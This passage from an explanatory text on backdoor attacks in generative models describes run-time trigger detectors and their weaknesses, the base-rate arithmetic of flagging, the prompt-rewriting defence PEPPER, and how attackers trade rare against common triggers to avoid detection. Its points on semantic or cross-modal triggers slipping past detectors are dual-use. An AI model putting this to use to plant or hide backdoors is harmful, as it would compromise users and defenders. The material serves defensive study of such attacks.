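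### Noticing the trigger in use

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still notice it in a prompt. Several tests for image generators look for the unusual influence that a trigger has on the output:

- T2IShield examines how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word, because a trigger can make the response patterns of the other words look alike.
- UFID makes several changes to the input and compares the resulting pictures, which tend to stay similar if a trigger is forcing a fixed result.
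- NaviT2I measures how much the network's internal activity changes in the early denoising steps when individual words are missing.

These tests suit triggers with a fixed form. They should be less reliable for a trigger defined by meaning, such as the cat chasing a butterfly in the attack by Chen and colleagues, because it doesn't depend on any single word. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares a new detector with all three on five attacks, but every trigger is a fixed string, such as an invisible character, "cool car" or "I like this photo", so good results wouldn't show that a detector can recognise a trigger defined by meaning.

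The same study tests each attack on 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 triggered ones, a balance very unlikely in ordinary use. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of both kinds, and 1 prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger. Among a million prompts, it would catch 95 of the 100 triggered ones and wrongly flag about 50,000 others, so only about 1 in 500 flagged prompts would contain the trigger. A service could use such a detector to select prompts for a second check, but not to block them automatically.

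*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the prompt in very different words that should still produce a similar picture, and adds a few unobtrusive details. This removes the trigger and moves the prompt away from related words, to which the backdoor's effect can spread. The defence doesn't need to identify suspicious prompts or have access to the model's weights, and it worked especially well against attacks on the text encoder. If the trigger is the scene itself, it might survive, because the new prompt still has to describe a similar picture.

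Detection while the model is in use can also miss a trigger that arrives through a different kind of input. For example, an attacker who knows a written trigger can activate it with an altered image.

### Rare and common triggers

The choice of trigger affects how often users activate the backdoor by accident and how easily a defender can notice the attack. An invisible character almost never appears in a prompt by accident, but a filter for unusual characters would find it immediately. The phrase "cool car" wouldn't look suspicious, but people who want a picture of a cool car will type it and activate the backdoor unintentionally.

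Suppose a service handles $n$ prompts, the trigger appears by accident in a share $r$ of them, and the attacker uses it $a$ times. The attacker's share of all its appearances is

$$\frac{a}{a + nr}.$$

In a log of 10 million ordinary prompts and 100 attacks, if the trigger appears by accident once in 10 million prompts, 99% of the prompts containing it are attacks, and a search for it would return almost nothing else. If it appears by accident once in 1,000 prompts, 10,000 ordinary prompts contain it, and the attacker's share falls to 1%. But if the backdoor works reliably, nearly all of those 10,000 ordinary prompts also produce the target behaviour.

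Accidental activation can also reveal the trigger. A user who gets a strange answer to a 20-word prompt can delete one word at a time and find a one-word trigger in at most 20 tries. A common trigger is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long unless its effect is hard to notice, such as a slightly biased answer or a subtle flaw in a program.

Khilar cites a theoretical result that supports the same conclusion. It says that a backdoor unavoidably reduces performance on clean inputs, and that the reduction grows with how common ordinary inputs are near the trigger. A trigger that combines common words or objects that rarely appear together might avoid this reduction, but only if the model learns to ignore each part on its own. The image-editing models trained on pairs of triggers did not learn to do this.
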